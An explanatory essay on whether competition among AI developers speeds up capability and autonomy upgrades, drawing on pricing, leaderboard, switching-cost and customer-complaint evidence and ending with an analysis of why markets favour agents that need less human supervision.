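# How competition between firms drives capability upgrades in AI products

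## AI products, their makers and the claim that rivalry speeds them up

Only a few firms train AI systems at the highest level of ability, and they sell them to mostly the same customers. Observers and the firms themselves often claim that rivalry forces the firms to release smarter and more independent products sooner than they otherwise would. If that is right, competition helps to set the speed of AI development, and a single firm that wanted to go slower could do little to change that speed. Whether the claim is right depends on how these firms earn their money and on what counts as faster development.

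### From model to product

A *model* is the trained system, a very large set of numbers used to turn a request into text, code or images. Most of the cost comes from pre-training, when the developer first trains the model on vast amounts of text. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024), an economics paper on the structure of the AI market, cites an estimate of $130 million for the computing alone behind Google's Gemini Ultra of 2023. Fine-tuning then adapts the model to particular uses with much less data and computing. Answering one more request costs little by comparison, so a developer that has paid for pre-training wants as many paying users as it can find.

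A *product* is what customers use: a model plus an interface, tools and limits. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Anthropic's products Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 share the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards around cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts it mainly to organisations it has vetted. A product can therefore improve without any change in the model's abilities. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 blocks about 55% fewer legitimate requests than the previous version. Customers will notice this improvement, but it need not reflect any new ability.

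An *agent* is a product that carries out many steps towards a goal with little human supervision. ETV Bharat's *From Wearable Agent To Heavy Coding* (2026) describes two: Meta's Muse, which can book event tickets or track expenses from a smartwatch, and OpenAI's "dots", always-on assistants that can test an app on one computer while the user keeps coding on another.

A model's *release* is the day customers can first use it, which may be long after training ended. The *frontier* is the highest level of ability among models available on a given date.

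### Who sells, and for how much

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google lead the field at the end of 2026. Meta, Elon Musk's SpaceXAI and a group of Chinese firms including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot follow them. Some of these firms publish open models, which anyone can download. TecAdmin collected most of the list prices below from the developers' pages; the figure for Meta comes from ETV Bharat. A token is a small unit of text, code or image that a model takes in or puts out.

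| Developer | Model | Release in November 2026 | Price per million tokens, input / output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 9th | $8 / $40 |
| Meta | Muse Ember | 9th | $0.10 / $0.50 |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon | 10th | $2 / $10, rising to $4 / $20 in December |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | 16th | $1.50 / $4.50 |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 17th | $8 / $40 |

Software firms and other heavy users pay these per-token rates. Individuals more often pay for a subscription, such as the Muse agent, which costs $20 or $100 a month in the United States. Large organisations sign enterprise contracts, under which they usually still pay according to how much they use.

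Anthropic's accounts give the best public view of how this works financially, because it published a prospectus in October 2026 before selling shares, while OpenAI postponed its own listing to 2027. Anthropic's revenue rose from $386 million in 2024 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the company calls its usage-based pricing "pay-for-intelligence". Kahn's *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (2026) attributes roughly 80% of the half-year's revenue to enterprise customers on metered fees. Amazon, Google and Microsoft rent computing power to Anthropic, resell Claude and compete with it, and Amazon and Google also own stakes in the company, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026).

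### Benchmarks and leaderboards

Customers can compare models using public benchmarks and leaderboards as well as their own experience. A *benchmark* is a fixed set of problems with an agreed way of marking the answers. MMLU, an early and widely cited benchmark, covers general knowledge and problem-solving in scientific subjects. A *leaderboard* ranks models by test scores or by users' votes between pairs of answers.

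The leaderboard that Korinek and Vipra use, LMSYS, runs on votes. Two models answer the same request and a user picks the better answer. Each model has a score on the Elo scale, which comes from chess, and the gap between two scores gives the chance that one model wins:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The difference between two models' scores gives the chance that one beats the other in a given vote. In November 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o led the original GPT-4 of March 2023 by 154 points, which gave it about a 71% chance of winning. It led Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro by only 37 points, a 55.3% chance, so first place on a leaderboard can change hands over differences that a customer would struggle to notice in a single answer.

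In 2026 developers also cite the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks into one number. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 took first place in November with a score of 65, passing Gemini 4 Carbon. Scores that developers publish about themselves need more care. When OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra eight days after Fable 5.2, it claimed to beat Fable by 5.5 points on a test of multi-step professional work, at 5% of the cost. FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, points out that OpenAI chose the test conditions and that Fable's result excludes nine tasks on which a fallback model had stepped in.

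### The claim as a chain

Spelled out, the argument that rivalry speeds AI up has four links:

1. Customers notice when a product falls short, and they have somewhere else to go.
2. Developers therefore gain or lose revenue according to how good their models are relative to their rivals' models.
3. They respond by spending more on research and by releasing new models.
4. The frontier then moves sooner than it would have moved without the rivals.

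Much of Anthropic's revenue comes from contracts that let customers cut their usage or quit with little or no notice, Kahn reports, though the company has been trying to move them into multi-year deals with a minimum spend. Even so, by September 2026 the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much in total, after subtracting those who cut back or left, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Some of them may have increased their spending with OpenAI just as much, which this figure doesn't measure.

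Some evidence suggests that a developer's revenue depends on how its models compare with its rivals'. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports, citing the prospectus, that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in one recent quarter came from models less than six months old. This shows that new models sell, but a monopolist whose customers always moved to its latest version would report the same figure. A developer whose growth slowed after its models fell behind would be better evidence, and Anthropic may be an example. Its growth dropped from 145% in the second quarter of 2026 to 45% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger thezvi, attributes the drop largely to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with the competition. It also mentions a seasonal dip in usage and customers' problems with Anthropic's data-retention rules, and one quarter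 at one firm is too little evidence to separate these causes.

Korinek and Vipra noticed that OpenAI had repeatedly released an update shortly after another developer took first place on LMSYS. In an earlier version of their paper, they put the gap at less than a week on one occasion, in August 2024. Training a large model takes longer than that, so OpenAI must have had most of that update ready. This is good evidence that rivals affect the timing of releases, but almost no evidence about whether they affect research.

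The final link, the claim that rivalry speeds up upgrades, is the hardest to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without the rivals. The word "faster" also causes problems here.

### Three things people call "faster"

People who say that competition speeds up AI may mean that a given model ships earlier, as in the usual account of ChatGPT's hurried launch in 2022. They may mean that models ship more often. Or they may mean that the abilities of the most advanced models grow more each year than they would without competition.

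Both changes in releases can happen without any change in the rate of progress. Suppose a developer's research adds 10 points a year to its best model's score on some test. With no close rival, it releases one model a year, after six months of checks. When a rival is close behind, it cuts the checks to two months and also releases the half-finished improvement between annual models.

| Date | Best model in the laboratory | Best on sale, no rival | Best on sale, with a rival |
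|---|---|---|---|
| January, year 1 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| March, year 1 | 60 | 50 | **60** |
| July, year 1 | 65 | **60** | 60 |
| September, year 1 | 65 | 60 | **65** |
| January, year 2 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| March, year 2 | 70 | 60 | **70** |
| July, year 2 | 75 | **70** | 70 |

Bold marks a release. With a rival, customers get the 60-point model four months earlier, and releases come every six months instead of every twelve. The laboratory column is the same with or without a rival, and so is the best model on sale every August.

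Bringing a release forward raises the frontier for a few months, but the gain is one-off because a developer can't cut the wait between training and release below zero. While the wait is shrinking, progress appears to accelerate. In the example, the developer's previous release was the 50-point model, the July before. From that July to March of year 1, the score rose 10 points in eight months, a rate of 15 points a year, although research never sped up. For rivalry to cause progress at the frontier itself, the scores in the laboratory column have to rise faster.

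Release counts are even weaker evidence. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts 44 models released by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta in 2026 up to 18 November, 12 of them in the last six weeks of that period. The list includes GPT-5.4 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which are small, cheap models not meant to be the best available.

### From one leader to a crowd

OpenAI had little competition in 2023. GPT-4, which it released that March, was well ahead of every other model, so customers who were unhappy with it had no better alternative. According to figures that Korinek and Vipra reproduce, OpenAI's own products took 39% of spending on generative AI at the end of the year, and Microsoft's products, which ran on the same GPT-4 models, took another 30%. Google DeepMind had 7%.

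A little over a year later, the lead was gone. In the October 2024 version of their paper, Korinek and Vipra counted 14 companies with models ranked above the original GPT-4 on LMSYS, and by November there were 16. Musk's firm, then called xAI, had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Developers had released or updated each of the top four models in the previous three months. OpenAI had updated GPT-4 seven times, making it more than three times as fast and cutting the cost per unit of output by 92%. Korinek and Vipra thought the market was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical goods undercut each other until the price barely covers the cost of one more unit.

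*Developments in Artificial Intelligence markets*, by the OECD economists André, Bétin and colleagues, found similar turnover among the models with the best trade-off between price and performance. Cheaper and better models replaced about 30% of them every month. Five or six developers took turns at this price-performance frontier, which differs from the frontier defined above because a model can join it by being cheap.

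The market of late 2026 is just as crowded. Yeni Şafak reports that no developer of paid models has held the lead for long, and the research institute Epoch AI puts open models only about four months behind closed ones. But the margins no longer look like Bertrand competition. Anthropic made an operating profit of close to $1 billion in the second quarter, and its computing and infrastructure costs for the half-year came to 55% of revenue. Computing capacity may be so short that sellers don't need to undercut each other, or customers may see differences between models that they will pay for. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled more than half of text traffic in August, yet Anthropic collected nearly two-thirds of the spending, which fits the second explanation.

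### Rivalry and the other explanations

In *Can AI's leaders really put aside rivalry for the common good?*, a Financial Times commentary from September 2026, Murgia argues that the split between OpenAI and Anthropic has produced a race towards ever more powerful models. She notes that Anthropic cited pressure from competitors when it loosened its pledge to hold back models it could not make safe. But she attributes the race partly to each firm's belief that it should be the one to build powerful AI because its rival is flawed. This ideological motive would remain even if customers never switched between the firms.

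Others would explain the upgrades first by growth in computing power. Researchers have found regularities, known as scaling laws, that predict how much a model improves as its developer uses more computing to train it. Korinek and Vipra report that leading developers increased that computing about 4.1-fold a year over fifteen years. Most of those years came before there was a market for chatbots, which is evidence against the idea that today's commercial rivalry started the trend, though rivalry may well be helping to fund it now.

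A newer explanation for progress is that AI systems help with AI research. In thezvi's reading, this is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and the company told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. The explanations overlap because rivalry gives developers a reason to pay for computing and AI-assisted research, which are means of progress. The disagreement is about how much of either a developer without rivals would have bought.

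## How dissatisfied customers put pressure on AI developers

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that unhappy customers can leave, which he called *exit*, or complain in the hope that the seller will improve, which he called *voice*. A ChatGPT subscriber exits by cancelling, and a software firm exits by sending its requests to another developer's model. Customers in this market mostly complain through support tickets, Reddit threads and the thumbs-down button under an answer.

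When customers leave, the developer loses money, so its managers can't ignore it for long. But they can't tell from a cancelled subscription whether the customer wanted a smarter model, a cheaper one or fewer refusals. They learn more from complaints, because people who complain usually name the problem. However, a complaint alone doesn't lose the developer any money, and the people who post on Reddit may want different things from the millions who don't. Managers have most reason to listen when the people complaining could easily leave.

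Hirschman also described cases where exit failed to improve anything. Nigeria's railways stayed bad even though their customers could use lorries instead. The customers who cared most about good service had switched to lorries, so the railways lost their most demanding critics, and public money covered the losses. He also pointed out that rival firms with the same fault may swap disappointed customers. Each firm then gains about as many as it loses, so its revenue doesn't fall. AI developers could be in this position with faults that all their models share, such as making up facts.

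### Frustration and the cost of leaving

Economists often describe the choice between two products with a *logit* formula. Suppose a rival's product is better than the customer's current one by g units of utility, a measure of how much customers value a product, and that moving to the rival costs s units. The share of customers who stay is

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + e^(g − s))

where e is about 2.718. Some customers stay even when the rival's product is better on average, because tastes differ. This is the Elo formula on a different scale, with a switching cost included. Half a unit of utility corresponds to about 87 Elo points, more than twice ChatGPT-4o's lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro in November 2024.

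If the rival is better by 0.5 units and switching is free, 1 / (1 + e^0.5), or 38%, of customers stay. If switching costs 2 units, 1 / (1 + e^(−1.5)), or 82%, stay. Customers have the same reason to be frustrated in both cases, but far fewer leave in the second. With a switching cost of 2, the rival's lead would have to grow to 2.5 units before the share staying fell to 38%.

Switching costs also change how much a developer gains by improving. The table shows what happens if it catches up with the rival completely.

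| Switching cost | Stay when the rival leads by 0.5 | Stay after the developer catches up | Gain, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.8% | 50.0% | 12.2 |
| 2 | 81.8% | 88.1% | 6.3 |
| 4 | 97.1% | 98.2% | 1.1 |

The same improvement keeps about eleven times as many customers when switching is free as when it costs 4 units. So the pressure on a developer depends as much on switching costs as on customer frustration.

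The formula covers only people who already have a supplier. First-time buyers have nothing to switch from, so developers have to compete for them on the merits of the product even if existing customers cannot easily leave. Because the market is growing so fast, attracting new customers may matter more to developers than keeping existing ones.

For firms that build their own products on a model, part of the cost of switching comes from their experience with that model. In the theory set out by Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, a firm that adapts a model for its users learns where the model fails and how best to instruct it. This makes the next model from the same family cheaper to adapt, while a rival's model would require the firm to learn much of this again. When the effect is strong enough, the developer does best by charging a low fee early on,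 so that customers use its model heavily and gain the experience that later keeps them from leaving. The developer can therefore keep customers without making a better model. The theory can't show whether developers do this at the expense of research, because it holds the quality of the models fixed.

### What customers do when a new model appears

*The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how customers behave. It uses data from two sellers, OpenRouter and Microsoft's cloud service Azure. OpenRouter is a marketplace where a software firm can reach hundreds of models through one account and interface. It publishes the number of tokens each model handles, and the team collected daily figures for 2025. Azure supplied records of how much individual firms used each model between July 2023 and June 2025. Two of the four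 economists on the team work at Microsoft and another is affiliated with Amazon, and both companies sell access to models.

The ten most popular models on OpenRouter handled about 60% of its tokens in December 2025. The same ten had handled about 30% in September, and none of them was available in February. Demirer and colleagues chose the models by their December popularity, which exaggerates the shift, because any group chosen this way will have had a smaller share earlier. Still, customers must be switching quickly, since none of the ten was a year old.

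The leading developer also changed during the year. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, after it released Claude 3.5 and 3.7. Google climbed to just above 40% by the middle of the year with Gemini 2.0 and 2.5. Musk's xAI reached first place after it released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model, in late August.

A developer can lose market share without losing customers, though. When xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, use of the other leading models continued along its previous trend, so most of xAI's traffic seems to have been new. Price was also a large part of the model's appeal. xAI sold it as a fast, cheap alternative to existing coding models, subsidised it, and made it free inside Roo Code, a popular coding app. Anthropic and Google missed a chance to grow, which may worry a developer just as much as losing customers, but a more capable model wasn't the obvious remedy.

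Anthropic's launches mostly moved customers from one of its models to another. When it released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 24 February 2025, use of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell by nearly as much as use of the new model rose, while use of OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash fell very little. Users later moved from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 4 Sonnet in the same way, although many kept using the older model. On Azure in May 2024, firms likewise dropped the two most popular existing models soon after GPT-4o arrived. Both were almost certainly OpenAI models, since Azure offered no other widely used models at the time.

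The OpenRouter comparison covers only the 20 days on either side of each launch, so it would miss a firm that spent two months testing Claude before leaving Google. It also can't show how many customers would have left Anthropic if it hadn't released the new Sonnets.

Prices better support the claim that pressure from customers leads to upgrades. In any given week, the price of a closed model had a 1.8% chance of changing, compared with 5.5% for an open one. Anthropic launched Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Sonnet at nearly identical prices. Lisk (2026), in *Substitution Across LLM API Products in the OpenRouter Market*, fitted a more elaborate logit model to data up to February 2026. Prices of individual AI models again moved so little that he had to pool the AI models into groups to estimate how customers respond to price. Developers of closed models seem to compete mainly by offering a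 better model at the old price.

### Signs that the pressure is weaker than it looks

*Multihoming* means using several suppliers' models at the same time. Customers who multihome can easily shift work to a rival supplier. Demirer and colleagues studied firms on Azure, counting models rather than suppliers. They found that slightly more than half of firms used a single model in a given month in mid-2025, down from over three-quarters two years before. Most of the firms that used several models put more than 90% of their use on one of them. The researchers conclude that these firms were mainly trying models out.

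It is less clear that these firms were loyal. A demanding customer that tests the alternatives and then sends all its work to the best one would also have over 90% of its use on one model. Much of the multihoming was probably between different OpenAI models, and Azure's records wouldn't include any Claude use that a firm bought through Amazon. These figures are decent evidence that firms didn't split their work evenly between models, but we can't infer much from them about how readily a firm would leave OpenAI.

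Most customers also use models weaker than the best available. Demirer and colleagues scored each token by the model that handled it, using an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis index. In December 2025 the best model scored above 0.7, but the median token came from a model scoring about 0.44, and nine in ten tokens came from models at roughly 0.6 or below. Programming, which includes the work of coding agents, had the highest average of any use, at 0.51, while translation averaged 0.32. People who use AI to translate seem to have models about as capable as they want to pay for, so a rival would have trouble winning them over with a smarter one.

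Counting tokens understates how much frontier models matter to developers' revenue, because the best models cost more per token, as the gap between traffic and spending on Vercel suggests. Customers' standards are also rising. The median score was only 0.30 in January 2025. In a later version of the study for the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis interpret the rise as firms using lower prices to buy better models, according to a passage that asator quotes in the German blog post *LLMs werden radikal billiger*.

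Demirer and colleagues estimate that a company hosting an open model on OpenRouter gained only about 1.1% more tokens when it cut its price by 1%. I find this price result harder to explain away. Any company with enough computing power can host an open model, so customers can often buy the same one from several hosts. Switching between hosts takes almost no effort, so one would expect the cheapest to win nearly all the business.

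The estimate is rough because hosts differ in speed and reliability, and some customers let OpenRouter's software choose a host for them. But many customers evidently passed up a cheaper host for the same model. If they do that when switching takes almost no effort, habit and inattention must be a good part of what keeps customers from leaving.

### Who uses OpenRouter, and what newer data add

OpenRouter's customers can switch models unusually easily. Many are young firms that make apps, and programming accounts for nearly half of recent traffic. Because the marketplace lets firms change models without rebuilding their software, it will attract firms that expect to do so. Its data leave out customers such as a bank that buys ChatGPT directly for its staff, or a person who has talked to the same assistant for two years. OpenAI was not among the leading developers on OpenRouter in 2025.

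*Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025), an earlier study by one of the same economists, found that apps on OpenRouter commonly use several models at once, unlike the typical firm on Azure. In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 100 trillion tokens of traffic for OpenRouter and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. They found that new open models from developers such as Moonshot won substantial traffic within weeks, which they took as a sign of low switching costs. But they also found groups of early users who stayed with a model far longer than people who arrived later. They attributed this to a lasting fit that forms when a model meets a customer's needs early on. If so, developers have a reason to meet those needs before their competitors do.

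Ramp's *Summer 2026 Business Spending Report* (2026) has more recent data from a broader set of businesses, based on the transactions of more than 70,000 of them. Anthropic's adoption among American businesses rose by 21.8 percentage points between January and July 2026 and passed OpenAI's for the first time. Of the businesses that used either developer, 52% used both. The Azure data couldn't show this multihoming between rivals. Anthropic could therefore have gained many of these customers without OpenAI losing them, though a business counts as using both even if it spends almost everything on one. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) includes traffic data up to September 2026 and finds that developers' models have distinct strengths, which is a plausible reason for a business to pay for two.

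### What people complain about

The best available evidence on consumers is a survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (Awan, Munaf and Noor, 2026), which collected 388 responses from chatbot users in late 2025, mainly through Reddit. Of the 170 active users who gave complete answers, 82% had used at least two chatbots in the past six months. Awan and colleagues conclude that switching costs are negligible, since a user can open another browser tab.

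A price increase might not drive many paying customers to a competitor. Of 69 people surveyed who paid for ChatGPT, about 44% said they would keep their plan if the price went up by 25%, and 22% would move to a cheaper plan. Only 20% would go to a competitor, and the remaining 14% or so would stop using AI tools. People whose first chatbot was ChatGPT also rated it 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.82 among those who had started with something else. Habit could explain the gap, but it's also possible that people who started with ChatGPT and didn't like it had already left.

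The survey also asked what frustrated people most. Among 170 answers, 22% mentioned *hallucination* (models making things up), 15% refusals and other content restrictions, 10% forgotten context, 9% usage limits, and 8% slow responses. Fewer than 5% mentioned poor reasoning. The team sorted the answers without an independent check, so these numbers are approximate.

A developer might well need a more capable model to reduce hallucination or keep track of long conversations. It can loosen restrictions or raise usage limits without one, although higher limits require more computing power. Hallucination was a common complaint across the chatbots, and users of Claude, ChatGPT and DeepSeek were almost equally satisfied. Someone who leaves ChatGPT because it invents facts will probably have the same problem elsewhere, which is the situation Hirschman worried about.

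### GPT-5 and the return of GPT-4o

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it retired several older models in ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, which had been the default for most users. *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (Willison, 2025) identifies the loss of GPT-4o as the biggest single complaint in OpenAI's question-and-answer session on Reddit. According to Notebookcheck (2025), many long-time users found GPT-5 colder and more mechanical, and some vowed to cancel unless GPT-4o came back. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) attributes the anger to the router, the software that decides which version of GPT-5 answers a request.

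Some users said they had already cancelled their subscriptions, TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*. It is unclear how many did, but OpenAI gave way within days. Sam Altman, its chief executive, announced the return of older models and higher usage limits for subscribers, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Brings Back Fan-Favorite GPT-4o After a Massive User Revolt*. By 13 August users could choose between automatic, fast and slower "thinking" modes, with up to 3,000 messages a week in the thinking mode, Tom's Hardware reported in *ChatGPT users revolt over GPT-5 release* (2025). Altman admitted that suddenly removing models people relied on for work "was a mistake", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Faces Backlash Over GPT-5 Rollout, Brings Back GPT-4o for Unhappy Users*.

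Most of the complaints about GPT-5 had little to do with capability. Altman maintained that it was the better model, but many customers wanted the old one because they knew it and liked its tone. Others wanted higher message limits or control over which model answered them. Some also complained about speed and performance, but OpenAI's immediate concessions required no new research. It could respond quickly because it still had the old models and only had to make them available again.

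### The faults in Claude

Complaints about Claude in the same month took much longer to have an effect. Users began to report worse answers in early August 2025, and some suspected Anthropic of lowering quality on purpose to cope with demand. Anthropic denied this, and its *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on 17 September, attributed the problem to three separate bugs in the systems that run its models.

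Starting on 5 August, one bug sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer texts. It affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers made the problem worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of requests were misdirected. About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message misdirected during this period. Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. The third came from a fault in a compiler, a program that translates code for the chips, and could make a model skip the most likely next word.

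Anthropic received many complaints but struggled to use them. The bugs affected different models and platforms at different rates, so some customers complained while others saw nothing wrong. Anthropic's usual tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Its privacy rules also restricted engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. The company opened an investigation only in late August, when the complaints had become more frequent and persistent.

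Besides fixing the bugs, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on the systems that customers use, and better tools for investigating complaints. It also accepted a small loss of efficiency to make Claude's choice of words more exact. Customers had asked for Claude to work as well as it had in July, and a more capable model on the same faulty servers would have disappointed them too. In *Anthropic*, a blog post about the affair, Willison thought that the company's reputation for reliable service had suffered noticeably. Such damage gives a developer a commercial reason to spend engineers' time on reliability, which may leave less time for the next model.

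### Apple's Siri

Apple's customers wanted a more capable Siri, and some sued over the company's advertising after it postponed an upgrade to the assistant. Apple had announced the new version in June 2024, saying it would draw on a user's messages and emails, understand what was on the screen and carry out tasks inside apps. It advertised these features with the iPhone 16 but postponed them in March 2025. Craig Federighi, Apple's head of software, later explained that the company had a working version that wasn't reliable enough to release. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base Apple's next generation of models, including those behind Siri, on Google's Gemini.

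There is little sign that Apple made the agreement because it was losing customers. A dissatisfied user could open ChatGPT on the same iPhone at no cost to Apple, whereas leaving Apple meant replacing the phone and everything connected to it. Apple reported record iPhone revenue for the last quarter of 2025, when the new Siri was still unavailable. Public embarrassment and worry about future sales are more likely explanations.

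Apple was also a powerful customer itself. Bloomberg reported that Apple had considered models from Anthropic and OpenAI before choosing Google's, at a price of about $1 billion a year. A contract of that size gives developers a strong reason to have the better model when a large buyer is choosing. But Gemini already existed, so the immediate effect of the complaints about Siri was to bring it to more people, without improving the most capable models.

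## Why competition favours products that act with less supervision

When a company uses AI for work, its staff spend time explaining tasks, approving steps and correcting results. A developer can win that company from a rival with a product that needs less supervision, even if its answers are no better. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to increase *autonomy*, the amount of work a product does between one human decision and the next.

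### Gwern's argument against tool AI

In the early 2010s Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could remain a tool. A tool works out the best action and shows it to a person, as Google Maps does with a route, whereas an agent carries out the action itself. Karnofsky thought tools could be extremely useful and far safer than agents. The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first posted in 2016, that competition would favour agents.

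His reasoning starts from the slowest step in a process. If a person takes up a share h of the total time, and the AI's part becomes k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k)

If a person's part of a task takes half the total time, even an infinitely fast AI only doubles the speed. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law. As the AI gets faster, removing the person also saves a larger share of the time. If the AI works for nine minutes and a person checks for one, dropping the check saves 10% of the time. Once the AI needs only one minute, dropping the same check saves half.

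Customers might accept the delay if the check improved the result. Gwern argues that this benefit shrinks too, citing "advanced chess", in which people play with the help of programs. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. From about 2007, the humans' mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games. People who rarely do the work themselves also lose the skill to check it.

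Buyers also want the result more than advice on how to get it. A driver, for example, would rather arrive than receive good directions. Gwern concludes that agents "are what we and the free market want", though he grants that laws, unusual situations and fear of rare disasters may slow or stop their adoption. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a more recent essay from If Anyone Builds It, also argues that developers build agents because users want them.

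Gwern also thinks that agents will end up smarter than tools. An agent can do everything a tool can, since it can limit itself to giving advice, and it can also try things and learn from what happens. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo reached professional strength by learning to predict human moves, but needed to play against itself to become superhuman. If this holds generally, a developer that refuses to build agents will eventually sell products that give worse advice than its competitors' agents.

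Language models get much of their ability from predicting a fixed body of text, without acting on anything. But training by trial and error has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Gwern's claim about learning seems right for this kind of work but less certain elsewhere.

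### When less checking pays

Suppose a programmer uses an AI product that stops ten times during a task for approval, and each check takes three minutes. The task costs 30 minutes of attention. A rival's product asks for approval only once, at the end, which saves 27 minutes. However, it sometimes goes wrong early and carries on. The programmer then spends c minutes cleaning up and redoes the task with the more closely supervised product, which we can assume never fails. If the rival's product fails with probability p, it costs on average

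3 + p(30 + c)

minutes of attention. That is less than 30 as long as p is below 27 / (30 + c).

| Clean-up after a failure | Failure rate at which the advantage disappears |
|---|---|
| None | 90% |
| 30 minutes | 45% |
| 4 hours | 10% |
| One 40-hour week | 1.1% |

When failures are harmless, a product can fail most of the time and still be worth using. Programming is often close to this case because a programmer can restore earlier code within seconds. An agent that emails customers or changes a live database is much closer to the bottom of the table.

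A developer that sells agents also has more to gain from a better model than one that sells closely supervised assistants. Suppose each of the ten steps has a 3% chance of going wrong. The chance of at least one error is 1 − 0.97^10, or 26%, so the less supervised product saves time only if fixing the errors takes less than about 73 minutes. If a better model cuts the error rate to 1% per step, that chance falls to just under 10%, and the limit rises to more than four hours. The same improvement does little for a product with ten checkpoints, since its user still spends 30 minutes approving steps.

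These break-even rates are optimistic because they assume the final check finds every failure. A person who spends three minutes checking a long piece of work will miss some.

### From completing lines to finishing projects

Programmers, who already buy some of the most capable models, were also the first to adopt agents in large numbers. DoNews' *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026) points out that their tasks are clear and that they can use tests to check whether an agent has finished the job.

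GitHub, which Microsoft owns, opened Copilot to all programmers in June 2022 at $10 a month. It used an OpenAI model to suggest the next line or few lines as the programmer typed. This saved typing, but programmers still had to judge the suggestions and plan the work themselves. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, could write a whole function from a description and explain an error message. But it had no access to the rest of the project, so programmers had to copy code into a browser and paste the answers back.

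Cursor, a code editor that the start-up Anysphere launched in 2023, removed the need to copy code into and out of a chatbot by putting one inside the editor, with access to the project's files. GitHub made its own version, Copilot Chat, generally available that December. Programmers still had to run the code, show the chatbot what had failed and ask for another attempt. In November 2024 Cursor added an agent that could find the relevant files and run commands itself. In February 2025 GitHub previewed an agent of its own, and Anthropic previewed one called Claude Code. OpenAI released Codex in April as a program for the user's own computer, and in May as an online service that could work on several tasks at once. These agents edit files across a project, run the tests and try again when something fails.

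Each new product removed a chore that the previous one had left to the user, as Gwern's argument predicts. But rivalry may not be the main reason, since so many agents appeared within a few months, soon after models became good enough for this kind of work. When the start-up Cognition showed Devin, an agent for whole programming projects, in March 2024, it was still too unreliable to displace simpler tools.

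Evidence of matching is clearer in features that developers added later. According to Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Claude Code and Codex can both pursue a stated goal, hand parts of a task to helper agents, run work automatically and review code. At the most autonomous end, the user steps in only when something fails.

Карпова's *Anthropic заявила о прогнозируемой годовой выручке в $1 млрд от Claude Code* (2025) reports that Claude Code's annualised revenue was more than $1 billion about six months after its release in May 2025. Huxiu's *OpenAI Codex活跃用户破2000万，Claude Code增速放缓* (2026) puts it at about $2.5 billion in February 2026 and over $14 billion in June. Growth then slowed. TickerTrends, a data firm quoted by DoNews, estimates that annualised revenue stayed between $14.3 billion and $14.5 billion for most of July. In the four weeks to 10 August, Claude Code grew by 5.2% and Codex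 by 20.8%. Some programmers may have moved to Codex, but Anthropic may also have run out of programmers who were easy to win.

The investment firm Menlo Ventures estimates that companies spent $34 billion on AI coding products in 2026, 7.7 times as much as the year before. Claude Code and Codex took $24 billion of this, up from about $1 billion (Rojas, 2026, *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*). Independent companies such as Cursor and Cognition grew 2.9-fold to $10.1 billion, but their implied share fell from nearly 80% to 30%. The developers that train the models now earn most of this money, which gives them a direct reason to train models for long tasks. Anthropic was already emphasising longer coding tasks when it released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025 (Financial Express, 2026, *From AI safety startup to Wall Street*).

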